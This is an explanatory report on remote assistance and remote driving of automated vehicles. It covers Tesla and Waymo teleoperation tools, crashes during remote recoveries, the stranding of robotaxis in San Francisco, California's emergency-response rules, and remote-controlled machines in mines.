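In shared control, the person has the same steering wheel and pedals as in remote driving, but software in the car detects obstacles and overrides the person's commands to prevent a collision or keep the car on the road. In one version, the software takes more authority over the steering as its estimate of the risk rises. In another, the person steers while the software keeps a safe speed and distance from other traffic. Researchers tested several of these systems only in simulation, so it is uncertain how well they would work on a busy street.

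In trajectory guidance, the person sends the car a path and a speed for each part of it. The car makes the small steering corrections needed to follow the path, but the person still has to watch the scene and do all the planning. In an early version, the person sent segments several meters long and could not adjust what the car was already doing. The car stopped at the end of each segment unless the person had sent another. A later version turns every movement of the wheel and pedals into a new path that ends in a standstill, so the person can react faster but has to plan more often.

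*Trajectory Guidance* (2024) identifies having to supply new segments constantly as a significant drawback and discusses drawing longer paths with a mouse. Longer paths reduce the person's work but commit the car for longer. A 20-meter path at 10 miles per hour lasts about four and a half seconds, easily long enough for a pedestrian to step off a curb. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one study that compared trajectory guidance with direct control. In that study, trajectory guidance coped better with delay and slippery surfaces but was slower.

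In waypoint guidance, the person clicks points on a map or camera image. The ADS plans its own path along them using what its sensors detect, and may depart from them. Waymo's path suggestions work similarly. Delay matters less than in direct control, but the person can't intervene quickly, so the car may stop and start a lot.

Path selection gives the person less to do. The car searches a map of free space for possible paths, groups similar ones and offers the best from each group. The person chooses one, and the car refines it to avoid obstacles, then follows it. Motional's agents do something similar when they approve a plan the car has proposed. The car has to find at least one usable path first, so path selection doesn't help if the car's planning has failed.

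In corrected perception, the person changes how the car perceives the scene and leaves the planning to the car. The person sees the objects the car has detected and draws an outline around one of them, and the car treats that area as free space or as an obstacle. This would suit SAE International's example of the empty bag. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts* reports one comparison, in which corrected perception took less mental effort than direct control.

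All six designs have a fast control loop that keeps the car on its path and a slower one that detects changes in the scene and alters the plan. They differ in whether a person or the vehicle runs each loop.

| Design | Who keeps the car on its line | Who responds to a new hazard | Who on board can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Remote driver | Remote driver | Nothing, though automatic emergency braking may act |
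| Shared control | Remote driver, with corrections from the car | Remote driver, with the car as a backup | The shared-control software |
| Trajectory guidance | The car | Remote driver | Nothing in the basic design |
| Waypoint guidance | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS |
| Path selection | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS |
| Corrected perception | The ADS | The ADS, using the corrected picture | The ADS, using the corrected picture |

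The designs form a range between assistance and driving, and a car's ability to refuse a person's command doesn't prove that the person is only advising. Under J3016, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS. Majstorović and colleagues still class shared control, in which the car can overrule the driver, as remote driving because the person steers.

The person's equipment also doesn't determine whether they are advising or driving. Someone clicking points with a mouse is giving trajectory guidance if the car strictly follows the points and speeds, or waypoint guidance if the ADS plans its own way between the points. In another version of waypoint guidance, a person drives a simulated car, and the real one follows the points recorded in the simulation. The real car still makes the final decision, although the person appears to be driving it.

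Corrected perception takes little work from the remote person, which may make one of its weaknesses easy to miss. If the person wrongly marks an area as an obstacle, the car takes a detour or waits. But if they mark a block of concrete as free space, the ADS may plan a path through it because it no longer treats the block as an obstacle. A separate emergency braking system that ignores the correction could still stop the car. Without one, the person may cause a crash that the ADS would otherwise have avoided, even though they never steer the car.

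### Tesla's advice, nudges and direct control

Tesla's letter of March 26, 2026, published with Interiano's, describes most of this range at one company. Staff in Austin and Palo Alto watch a queue of requests, and software connects them to a car when its ADS or a rider requests help. They can talk with riders, advise the ADS and change the car's path. They can also send discrete commands to lock or unlock the doors, reboot a system, change the destination or an intermediate point, or "nudge" the car forward or backward.

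Locking a door has no effect on how a car moves, and choosing a new destination is dispatch. A nudge, which Tesla describes only as "low-speed, short-distance repositioning", is harder to classify because Tesla doesn't explain who steers, how far the car goes or whether the ADS would stop for someone behind the car.

A person can order a car to move without driving it remotely. Waymo's riders can press a "Pull ahead" button when they don't like where the car has stopped. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California regulators, the car then proposes the next suitable place, and the rider can accept or cancel. The rider decides that the car should move, but the ADS finds the place and drives there. A Tesla nudge could work in the same way, or it could send the car backward a fixed distance regardless of what is in the way.

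If everything else fails, a Tesla employee may take direct control. The company says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. The employee can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and can then drive at up to 10. In its answer on cybersecurity, Tesla gives a stricter rule, that direct input can begin only when the car is stationary.

The ADS has to grant access before the employee can drive, so it can refuse the handover. Tesla doesn't mention whether it can overrule the employee after that. The company limits speed and acceleration but doesn't say whether the ADS keeps looking for obstacles. If the ADS can still brake for them, the design is shared control; otherwise, it is direct control with a speed limit.

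### Crashes with a Tesla employee in control

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three cases from Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote driver took over after a safety monitor in the car asked for help. In July 2025, the monitor asked for support because the ADS would not move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Neither car was carrying passengers.

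Both crashes happened below the 10-mile-per-hour limit that Tesla later described to Senator Markey. The limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, but it still allows enough speed to mount a curb. An employee who takes over at 2 miles per hour can then drive at up to 10, which gives the car 25 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

The Houston crash in May 2026 is harder to classify. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. In report 13781-15395, Tesla wrote that the car went onto a grassy slope while staff were supporting the ADS remotely. As the "remote assistance operator" continued the recovery, the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. The crash damaged property but injured nobody.

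Tesla's narrative is worded as assistance, but the company entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field for driver type. None of its earlier robotaxi crash reports had that entry. The speed would also fit a nudge, or several in a row, and Tesla didn't specify which tool the employee used. The driver entry is the better evidence because the company chose it to identify who was driving.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving remotely, using data available by late November. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but its count is consistent with Electrek's earlier one. Three of the five crashes, Houston and two others, happened after January 22, 2026, when Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not enter a remote driver in the driver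 field. These must be the Austin crashes, since Houston was the first report with that entry, so Tesla appears to have identified remote drivers consistently since then.

In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. A Level 4 vehicle may need this kind of help, and Motorhead accepts that the crashes don't disqualify Tesla from that level.

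Tesla nevertheless reported its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five. The entry could mean that the ADS had been driving shortly before the crash, or that it was still doing part of the driving while the employee steered. If it was still supposed to prevent collisions, it failed to stop the car for a fence and a barricade, which an ADS should normally detect. If it wasn't, the remote driver had to avoid them alone. Either way, the Austin crashes show that the remote driver could not depend on the car to correct a mistake.

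The crash reports don't show how risky Tesla's remote driving is. Uneventful recoveries don't produce crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a report ended in a collision would be true of any company. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff take over. Motorhead reports that its driverless robotaxis covered nearly 2 million miles through September, but calculating a crash rate for remote driving would require the much shorter distance that employees drove.

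Motorhead also found more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, none of which describes a person driving remotely at the time of the crash. This supports those companies' statements that their agents don't drive. But the reports can't show whether Waymo has ever used its tool for moving a stopped car, since a successful move would leave no crash report.

### Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool

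Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. In its February 2026 letter to Markey, Waymo said a specially trained member of its Event Response Team could "prompt the AV to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance". The steering stays at fixed angles as the car leaves the lane. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

At 2 miles per hour, a car would take about 11 seconds to move 10 meters. Another vehicle traveling at 65 miles per hour would cover about 325 meters in that time. The Waymo would be unlikely to hurt anyone it ran into at such a low speed, but other traffic could hit it. The main safety decision is therefore when to start moving, and Waymo doesn't explain whether the agent or the ADS makes it.

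Three weeks before the letter, Waymo had described the tool differently in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state. In a footnote in the January 2026 filing, which included an updated passenger safety plan, Waymo wrote that its agents "are able to remotely reposition the Waymo AV under strict parameters", including a very low speed and a very short distance.

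People discussing Waymo online have quoted an almost identical sentence that uses the words "remotely move". The most likely source is an earlier version of the plan, submitted with Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025). Moving a car and repositioning it are much the same thing, so the change in wording matters little.

The difference between "reposition" and "prompt" matters more. An agent who repositions a car moves it, while an agent who prompts it gives an order that the ADS carries out. Only "prompt" fits easily with Waymo's statement, in the same letter to Markey, that nobody can start driving its cars remotely.

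The two documents also differ in detail. The letter gives the speed and mentions the fixed steering, which suggests the agent can't steer freely. The letter presents the tool as one for fast roads, while the January plan mentions leaving a freeway lane only as an example of its "very limited circumstances". The plan doesn't mention that the tool had been used only in training. Neither document explains who selects the steering angles or whether the ADS can stop the movement.

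CPUC (2026) responded to the filing on August 14, after receiving eight responses and no protests. Its letter also covered a supplement from Waymo, so the January wording may not be final.

Waymo says on its blog that its service "does not rely on remote drivers". That would be true even if the emergency tool counted as remote driving, because a service can have such a tool without relying on it.

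Electrek compares Waymo's tool with the recovery in Houston. Both can free a stuck car, but Waymo's tool moves a car forward at fixed steering angles, which would probably have been little help in turning around on a dead-end road. Tesla's direct control gives the employee more freedom, so it can solve more problems but also allows more mistakes.

### A test in four questions

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any remote input:

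1. Who sets the steering and speed?
2. How long does the person's control last, and how often does the person have to correct the car?
3. Does the ADS still avoid collisions while the car moves?
4. Can the ADS refuse the input or stop carrying it out?

A person who sets the steering or speed from moment to moment is driving, even if the car can override a command, as in shared control.

A person is also driving if the ADS isn't watching for collisions during a movement the person has ordered, because somebody has to watch for hazards. J3016 therefore classes the person with the key fob as a remote driver. For the same reason, trajectory guidance is remote driving even though the car turns its own wheels.

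A person is assisting if the ADS sets the steering, sets the speed, keeps avoiding collisions and can refuse the person's instructions. Any other combination is a mixed case, and stating which of the four conditions hold is more informative than choosing a label.

| Case | Who sets steering and speed | How long the person's input lasts | Does the ADS avoid collisions? | Can the ADS refuse? | Result |
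|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo path suggestion | The ADS | One suggestion at a time | Yes | Yes, by design | Remote assistance |
| Motional plan approval | The ADS | One approval | Yes | Yes, by design | Remote assistance |
| Tesla nudge | Not stated | One short move | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Waymo 2 mph tool | Speed and steering angles are fixed; who selects the angles is not stated | One short move | Not stated for this tool | Not stated for this tool | Unclear |
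| Tesla direct control, including the Austin crashes | Remote driver | Until the recovery ends | Not stated | At the handover; not stated afterward | Remote driving |
| Houston crash | Probably the employee | Several moments of a recovery | Not stated | Not stated | Probably remote driving |
| Vay delivery | Remote driver | The whole trip to the customer | No ADS, though other safety systems may act | No | Remote driving |

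Two of the unclear results come from missing information. For example, if the ADS checks behind a Tesla before a nudge and stops for a pedestrian, the nudge is close to Waymo's "Pull ahead" button. If the car moves a fixed distance without checking, the employee is briefly driving it.

If Waymo's general assurances about its ADS also apply to the 2-mile-per-hour tool, the tool gives a discrete command and is closer to assistance than to driving. But an agent would need the tool only when the ADS had not moved the car out of danger. Part of the ADS might have failed, and general assurances about it are least reliable in that situation. Waymo could settle the question by explaining what the ADS still does while the tool is in use.

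Even with full information, the test doesn't show exactly when repeated commands become driving, and J3016 sets no minimum number or duration that would settle it. One nudge is a single order, but ten in a row, with a change of steering before each, let a person guide a car around a corner in short steps. This closely resembles the early form of trajectory guidance, in which the car stopped after every few meters unless the person sent another segment. Majstorović and colleagues class that design as remote driving, so a long series of nudges probably counts as remote driving too.

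A remote stop button is hard to classify for a different reason. Pressing it sets the car's speed to zero, but only once, and the ADS may carry out the stop. Majstorović and colleagues classify such limited powers separately, as remote monitoring, whereas BSI's definition can make the same person a remote driver. The four questions cover what the person and the car do, but the classification here also depends on what the employer expects the person to notice.

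The test can also understate a person's influence. It classifies the agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin as assistance, even though the Waymo appears to have passed the bus because of that answer.

Horns and loudspeakers are a minor but awkward case. Waymo's staff can play messages through a car's external speakers, such as a request for the driver behind to back up, and a message may include honking. J3016 counts using the horn as part of the driving task, so under a literal reading, someone who honks from an office could be a remote driver. It is more sensible to apply the four questions and classify that person as assisting, because the ADS still controls the car and monitors the road.

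## Crews who recover stranded vehicles on the road

Tesla's direct control and Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool are both meant to get a stopped car out of traffic without sending anyone to it. If such a tool doesn't work, or the company doesn't have one, a field crew has to go to the car and repair it, drive it away or tow it, so any driverless fleet needs people who can do this.

### Why a car gets stuck

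An ADS with no faults sometimes finds no path that meets its criteria. An assistance agent can suggest a path, but if the ADS rejects every suggestion, the car stays where it is. A failed sensor or computer is more serious, because the ADS may no longer perceive or plan well enough to carry out any suggestion.

A lost connection rules out both remote assistance and remote driving. An ADS may be able to pull over without a connection, but a car that needs an answer before it can proceed may not be able to. A car with a flat battery can't move at all, even if its software and connection are working.

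A collision may damage a wheel or a sensor, but even light contact can strand a car. In December 2025, two empty Waymos touched at low speed while turning around on a crowded dead-end street in San Francisco, and blocked a third. Waymo's roadside assistance team drove the two cars back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), so they were evidently still drivable. The Waymo that struck a student in Santa Monica a month later didn't need a crew to clear the lane, because an agent directed it to the curb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

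| Cause | Can an assistance agent help? | Could a remote driver help? | What a crew may have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptable path | Often, by suggesting one | Usually | Drive the car past the obstacle |
| Failed sensor or computer | Only if the ADS can still drive | Only if the cameras, link and electronic controls still work | Drive or tow the car |
| Lost connection | No | No | Drive the car, if the ADS can't continue alone |
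| Flat battery | No | No | Charge or tow the car |
| Collision | Only if the ADS can still drive | Only if the car is drivable | Inspect the car, then drive or tow it |

A fleet that relies on remote advice alone needs a person on site whenever the ADS cannot proceed, even if the car is in working order. Tesla uses direct remote control partly to avoid waiting for that person.

Remote driving can replace a crew's visit when the car works but the ADS doesn't know how to proceed, and perhaps when part of the ADS has failed. It can't do so when the battery is flat or the link is down. A remote recovery can also make things worse, as in Houston, where the car hit a tree stump.

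### From the decision to the tow truck

Someone first has to decide that the car won't move again unless a person goes out to it. At Waymo, the Event Response Team coordinates towing. Tesla's alternative to direct control is a field representative or first responder. In their letters to Senator Markey, none of the companies states how long it waits before sending someone. A short limit would waste trips, since most requests for help end within seconds, but a long one could leave the car blocking a lane while its crew was still at the depot.

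The people who arrive then have to make the scene safe. The stranded car may start moving while someone is standing in front of it, but remote staff can reduce this danger by ordering it to stay put. Other traffic may also hit the people at the scene, especially on a fast road, so they need the same precautions as at any breakdown, such as cones or a vehicle with flashing lights parked behind. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla don't explain in their letters who takes these precautions. After a serious collision, it would normally be the police.

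Remote staff can talk with any passenger before anyone arrives and, at Tesla, unlock the doors. California requires a two-way link for passengers in driverless cars. On a quiet street the passenger can usually get out and take another car, but on a freeway it may be safer to wait until the police have stopped the traffic.

Next, if the car can still move, a person takes the driver's seat and switches off the ADS. Waymo's roadside team does this. A police officer may also do it, as one did in Austin when a Waymo blocked an ambulance. In the letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says it creates many local jobs through "AV operations partners", so some of the people who look after its cars on the ground are probably contractors. Tesla refers to its own field representatives.

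A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can get in and drive it away. Zoox's letter doesn't mention field recovery, but NHTSA's permission for its demonstration program allowed remote driving for that purpose. This is consistent with Zoox's statement that its tacticians don't drive, as long as other employees do the recovery. An employee who steered the robotaxi from the sidewalk with a handheld controller would be a remote driver, like the person with the key fob. A company whose service relies on remote assistance may therefore still need a form of remote driving to clear the road.

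If the car can't move under its own power, a tow truck has to take it. An electric car with a flat battery usually needs a flatbed or wheeled dollies, because towing it with the driven wheels on the ground can damage the motors. Commercial firms towed some of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power outage.

### The power outage of December 20, 2025

The best official figures on recovery come from a hearing that a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held on March 2, 2026, which the county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarized in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, and first responders handled at least two of those removals.

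Manual retrievals were therefore about 4% of the stalls. Most of the other cars presumably moved on once an agent answered their requests, which suggests that Waymo lacked agents more than crews that evening. The percentage is rough because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, fewer than the official number of stalls. Either the fleet was larger or the official figure counts some cars more than once. If 1,000 cars stalled, the share would be about 6%.

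Waymo emphasized a different figure, the 7,000 dark signals it said its cars "successfully" handled, as reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Both figures can be right, since a car that blocked an intersection for 20 minutes and then crossed it safely could be counted in both.

At least three of the stalled cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation where the outage had begun. Waymo suspended its service that evening. Tow operators told Axios they towed Waymos for hours before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

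At the hearing, Waymo apologized and explained that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. A firefighter who needed a car moved could therefore have had to wait. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

City officials argued that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that removals relied too much on first responders. Emergency workers handled only two of at least 63 removals, but each took them away from other duties on a night when the city badly needed them. Waymo told the supervisors that it had adjusted its ADS, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, so the hearing didn't establish a typical recovery time.

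Koopman told Newsday that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. That would have kept more cars from getting stuck, though it wouldn't have freed the ones already stranded.

Remote driving would probably have been of little use that night, because the outage, as Axios reported, had also knocked out cellular networks.

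### Flat batteries on July 4, 2026

Waymo's next large failure in San Francisco again involved cars that could not have moved even with an agent's help. More than 100,000 people came to the city for the Fourth of July fireworks, and the Golden Gate Bridge was closed. As the crowds left, dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One witness counted about 20, while Waymo said the traffic had disrupted the operations of "several" vehicles.

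*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how some robotaxis ran out of power while idling and blocked traffic for hours. An electric robotaxi uses energy even when stationary, because its sensors, computers and air conditioning stay on. If these drew 3 kilowatts and the battery had 9 kilowatt-hours left, the car would run flat after three hours of standing still.

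Waymo worked with officials to clear the cars, but tow trucks had to remove some of them. Because a company knows how much charge each car has, it can prevent such failures by sending cars that are running low out of the area before the crowd leaves. Once traffic has stopped, those cars can't get out, and a tow truck has to get through the same jam to reach them.

Many people in the area also lost cell phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that Waymo's few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time even if the cars were connected. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, which is in line with Koopman's estimate.

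The city also raised a problem with the manual overrides that are supposed to let emergency workers move a car themselves. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that, according to reports from July 4, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter but doesn't explain what went wrong. Flat batteries may be part of the explanation, because an override can't move a car that has no power. A failure on a car that was still running would be more worrying, since police and firefighters may need to move it in seconds.

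### How fast a company must respond in California

California's newest requirements for dealing with emergency services had taken effect on July 1, three days before the fireworks. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, set them out in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For Level 4 and 5 vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds fully loaded, a company has to certify that it has:

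- an emergency telephone line on which remote staff who know the vehicle's situation pick up within 30 seconds
- a two-way voice device through which an official near the vehicle can reach remote staff within 30 seconds
- remote staff who can immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs

When officials send an electronic message closing off an area, the company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

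The law behind these rules partly exempts heavier commercial trucks and lets the DMV write separate requirements for them (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*, 2025). It applies only to autonomous vehicles with no human operator on board. The DMV defines an autonomous vehicle as one with an ADS, so a remotely driven rental car like Vay's appears to fall outside the law.

The 30-second limits address the problem from December, when Waymo was slow to answer its hotline. But the same section sets no deadline for clearing a stopped vehicle. A company could answer in 10 seconds, send a crew at once and still leave the car in the road for two hours without breaking any of these limits. The two-minute limit applies to the company's message to its fleet, and a car that is stuck or out of power can't move in response.

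California requires companies to explain in their plans for first responders how to get the vehicle off the road, and to support responders' training, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company applying to deploy driverless cars must also describe what its staff will do when a car reaches a minimal risk condition.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release that announced the rules, lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. Read literally, however, the regulation doesn't require a company to install an override system. It requires that police and firefighters be able to use one to immobilize or move the car "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system".

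### Which stops the state counts

The new rules also require companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", which could eventually give the public better figures than those from the December hearing. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless vehicle can't continue the driving task. Someone must then retrieve the vehicle, or drive it in person or remotely.

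Under the definition, a stop counts if a Tesla halts in a lane and an employee drives it away remotely, even if the stop lasts only a minute. If a Waymo waits in a lane for 20 minutes and then proceeds on an agent's advice, the stop probably doesn't count, because nobody had to retrieve or drive the car. Most of the 1,500 stalls in December might therefore never have appeared in the reports.

The distinction helps show how often an ADS needs a human driver to rescue it, but the length of the stop matters more to an ambulance crew. Reports would allow a fairer comparison between companies if they gave the duration of every long stop in a traffic lane, whatever ended it.

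### Penalties and proposals

The DMV can respond to poor performance by limiting a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, or by suspending its permit. It normally has to give 30 days' notice but can act immediately against an "imminent hazard". The state defines this as a condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury if operations continue while it investigates. Cars that repeatedly delayed ambulances might qualify.

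The DMV used this power in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, so it wasn't a penalty for slow recoveries.

San Francisco officials want more direct remedies. A city supervisor has called for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In his July letter, Lurie asked the state for a working override system, more openness from companies before and after major events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, the same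 month. Its supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

Some residents would rather keep Waymos off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work in some situations as a short-term measure, but not permanently. He pointed out that an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital on a crowded night.

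## Remote driving in mines, ports, yards and on sidewalks

People have operated heavy machines remotely in mines and ports for decades, though few companies drive vehicles remotely on public roads. American coal miners were using remote controls by 1984, and container ports introduced remote operation with their first automated stacking cranes more than two decades ago, according to Henriksson's *Next level remote operations*. By the end of 2024, the equipment maker Epiroc had a fleet of more than 3,450 driverless mining machines, and its competitor Sandvik later reported more than 1,000, according to AusIMM, a mining professionals' institute. These totals include machines that drive themselves, so they don't measure remote driving alone.

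### Why it started away from the road

Mines had a stronger safety reason than road operators to move the driver out of the vehicle. In a metal mine, a loader digs broken ore out of a stope, an underground chamber where rock may fall from the roof. A remote driver can operate the loader from a safe place. On coal stockpiles, a bulldozer can sink into a hidden void above the valve that drains the pile. After this happened in Queensland, Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Bulldozer enters coal valve void* (2025) advised mines that remote control offers the highest level of protection, because nobody has to be on the pile.

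Remote driving can be worthwhile in a mine even if every machine needs its own full-time driver, because it keeps the driver out of danger. Vay's remote drivers gain much less safety, since driving a small car through Las Vegas carries only ordinary risk.

Remote driving also saves mines time and can be more comfortable for operators. A dozer with a remote driver can return to work immediately after blasting, without waiting for the air to clear, according to Mining Weekly's *Cat® Remote Operator Station for Dozing Provides Safe, Comfortable Environment*. At a shift change, one operator takes another's seat. The NSW Resources Regulator reported that, after a loader fell into a stope in New South Wales in 2021, a worker said people preferred remote operation because an air-conditioned hut was much more comfortable than a cab.

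The owner of a mine or port can also decide who enters, close an area while machines are running and build its own communications network. In *Scaling Automation Without the Big-Bang*, a presentation for Sandvik, Wimal (2026) advises mines to plan a stable underground network from the start. Vay, by contrast, depends on public mobile networks.

### Operators killed by their own machines

Remote control doesn't always put the operator at a safe distance. Continuous mining machines, which cut coal with a rotating drum, typically have a remote control so the operator can stay back from the coal face. But the tunnels are narrow and visibility is poor, so operators often stand close to the machine.

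*Remote Control Fatal Accident Analysis Report* (Dransite and Huntley, 2008) examines 30 deaths involving these machines in the United States since October 1984. In 22 cases, the victim was operating the machine. Most of the deaths happened while the machine was moving to a new position, often when it turned and pinned someone against the tunnel wall. Dransite and Huntley, engineers at the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), found poor work practices in every case. They also blamed complacency and a "psychological detachment from the machine" that develops when people use remote controls. They concluded that training and rules alone would not prevent such deaths and recommended a device that stops the machine when someone comes too close.

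In such a system, miners wear a small unit that measures magnetic fields produced by the machine. As a miner approaches, the system gives a warning and then stops the machine. Bissert, Carr and DuCarme (2016) later reviewed 39 deaths between 1984 and 2015 and judged that the system could have prevented 32 of them (82%). By then, MSHA required it on nearly all continuous mining machines in underground coal mines.

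The estimate assumes that the device works and that miners wear it properly. On March 5, 2026, a machine pinned another operator against a coal wall, killing them. MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality* (2026) reminds mines to test the devices and make sure miners wear them, but doesn't say whether the device failed or the operator wasn't wearing it properly in this case.

Remote operators are safer when they work away from the machine. In January 2007, a loader in New South Wales trapped and killed the worker who was operating it by remote control. The NSW Mine Safety Investigation Unit found that nothing physically prevented the worker from approaching the moving loader. In a safety alert that year, Welsh, writing for the state government, asked mines to consider having operators work from a separate station rather than stand within sight of the machine. A remotely controlled machine also killed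 its operator in a Canadian mine in December 2023, according to the BC Mines Health, Safety and Enforcement Division's *Remote-Controlled Mobile Equipment in Mines* (2025).

J3016 would not distinguish these operators from someone in a distant control room. But the distance is decisive for the operator's own safety, so these deaths are not evidence against Vay's model, in which the remote driver is in an office.

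### Loaders at the George Fisher mine

At George Fisher, Glencore's zinc, lead and silver mine in Queensland, remote driving has declined as automation has improved. Operators used to drive the loaders remotely, mostly from underground, according to Glencore's *George Fisher mine digging new loaders as part of automation project*. In mid-2020, the mine began using new loaders with Sandvik's AutoMine system and moved the operators to the surface. An operator then drove a loader only while it filled its bucket, and the loader took the ore to the dumping point and returned by itself.

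In March 2022, the mine's manager described the same arrangement in GeoDrilling International's *Glencore hails AutoMine success*. Each loader needed a driver for only part of its cycle, so one person could operate several. Filling the bucket was probably the last job to automate because every pile of broken rock is different.

Sandvik (2025) reports that by 2025 the mine had ten loaders, which could now complete full cycles without human intervention. The mine had added three automated trucks in 2024, which worked on different levels from the loaders.

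Glencore reported a 40% increase in productivity in some parts of the mine before the new system was fully in place, but it also credited careful planning and scheduling. Gains from automating the loading itself appear smaller. In field tests at other mines, Sandvik's software increased the tons moved per hour by 8%, according to Mining Weekly's *Sandvik introduces AutoMine® AutoLoad 2.0 for improved autonomous bucket loading*. All these figures come from companies that sell or use the equipment.

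Wimal reports more than 9 million hours of AutoMine operation without an injury that kept someone off work. This is better evidence for keeping people out of the area than for the quality of the driving, because a machine is unlikely to hurt people in an area they can't enter. The manager of the George Fisher mine said that separating the loaders from the mine's other activities was one of the main reasons for automating them.

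Moving drivers to the surface also protects only the people who would have been in the cabs. In September 2025, about 800,000 metric tons of wet material rushed through a mine in Papua, Indonesia, and killed seven people, although the mine's loaders were already automated, according to Wimal.

### A dozer collision with nobody driving

Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, uses Caterpillar dozers that alternate between remote driving and automation. It equipped one dozer this way in 2015, had three by 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. One operator in a trailer handles all of them, remotely driving the first push in each strip of ground. The dozer then repeats the push on its own. After 12 passes without input, it stops until the operator reconnects. The operator can take over at any time.

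Caterpillar began testing this arrangement at the Black Thunder mine in Wyoming in late 2011. Four dozers there worked for more than 25,000 hours under remote or automated control and moved over 23 million cubic yards of material, according to OEM Off-Highway. That is about 900 cubic yards an hour, a rate that is hard to judge without a comparable figure for dozers with drivers on board.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how one of Wilpinjong's dozers reversed into an occupied excavator on May 27, 2019. The excavator's operator was clearing loose rock from a steep face behind the dozers and believed all the dozers were working at the other end of the site. A bank of earth with a gap in it separated the excavator from the dozers. When the excavator moved through the gap, the reversing dozer hit it and pushed it 1.5 meters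 sideways.

The dozer then hit the excavator several more times as it tried to reach its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its system detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator's operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

Nobody was driving the dozer that crashed. A trainee, supervised by an experienced operator, was in charge of the fleet and was busy with a fault on another dozer. The trainee's main screen showed that other dozer, though the cameras on the one that crashed still sent pictures to a small side panel. The dozer that crashed could not detect the excavator, whose position tracker had a broken sensor.

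In the terms used for road vehicles, neither a person nor an ADS was watching for hazards. The mine relied on the earth bank, a rule against entering an active strip and a conversation about who would work where. It had considered automatic collision avoidance but decided it was not reasonably practicable. Its risk assessment failed to consider whether more dozers would require more protection.

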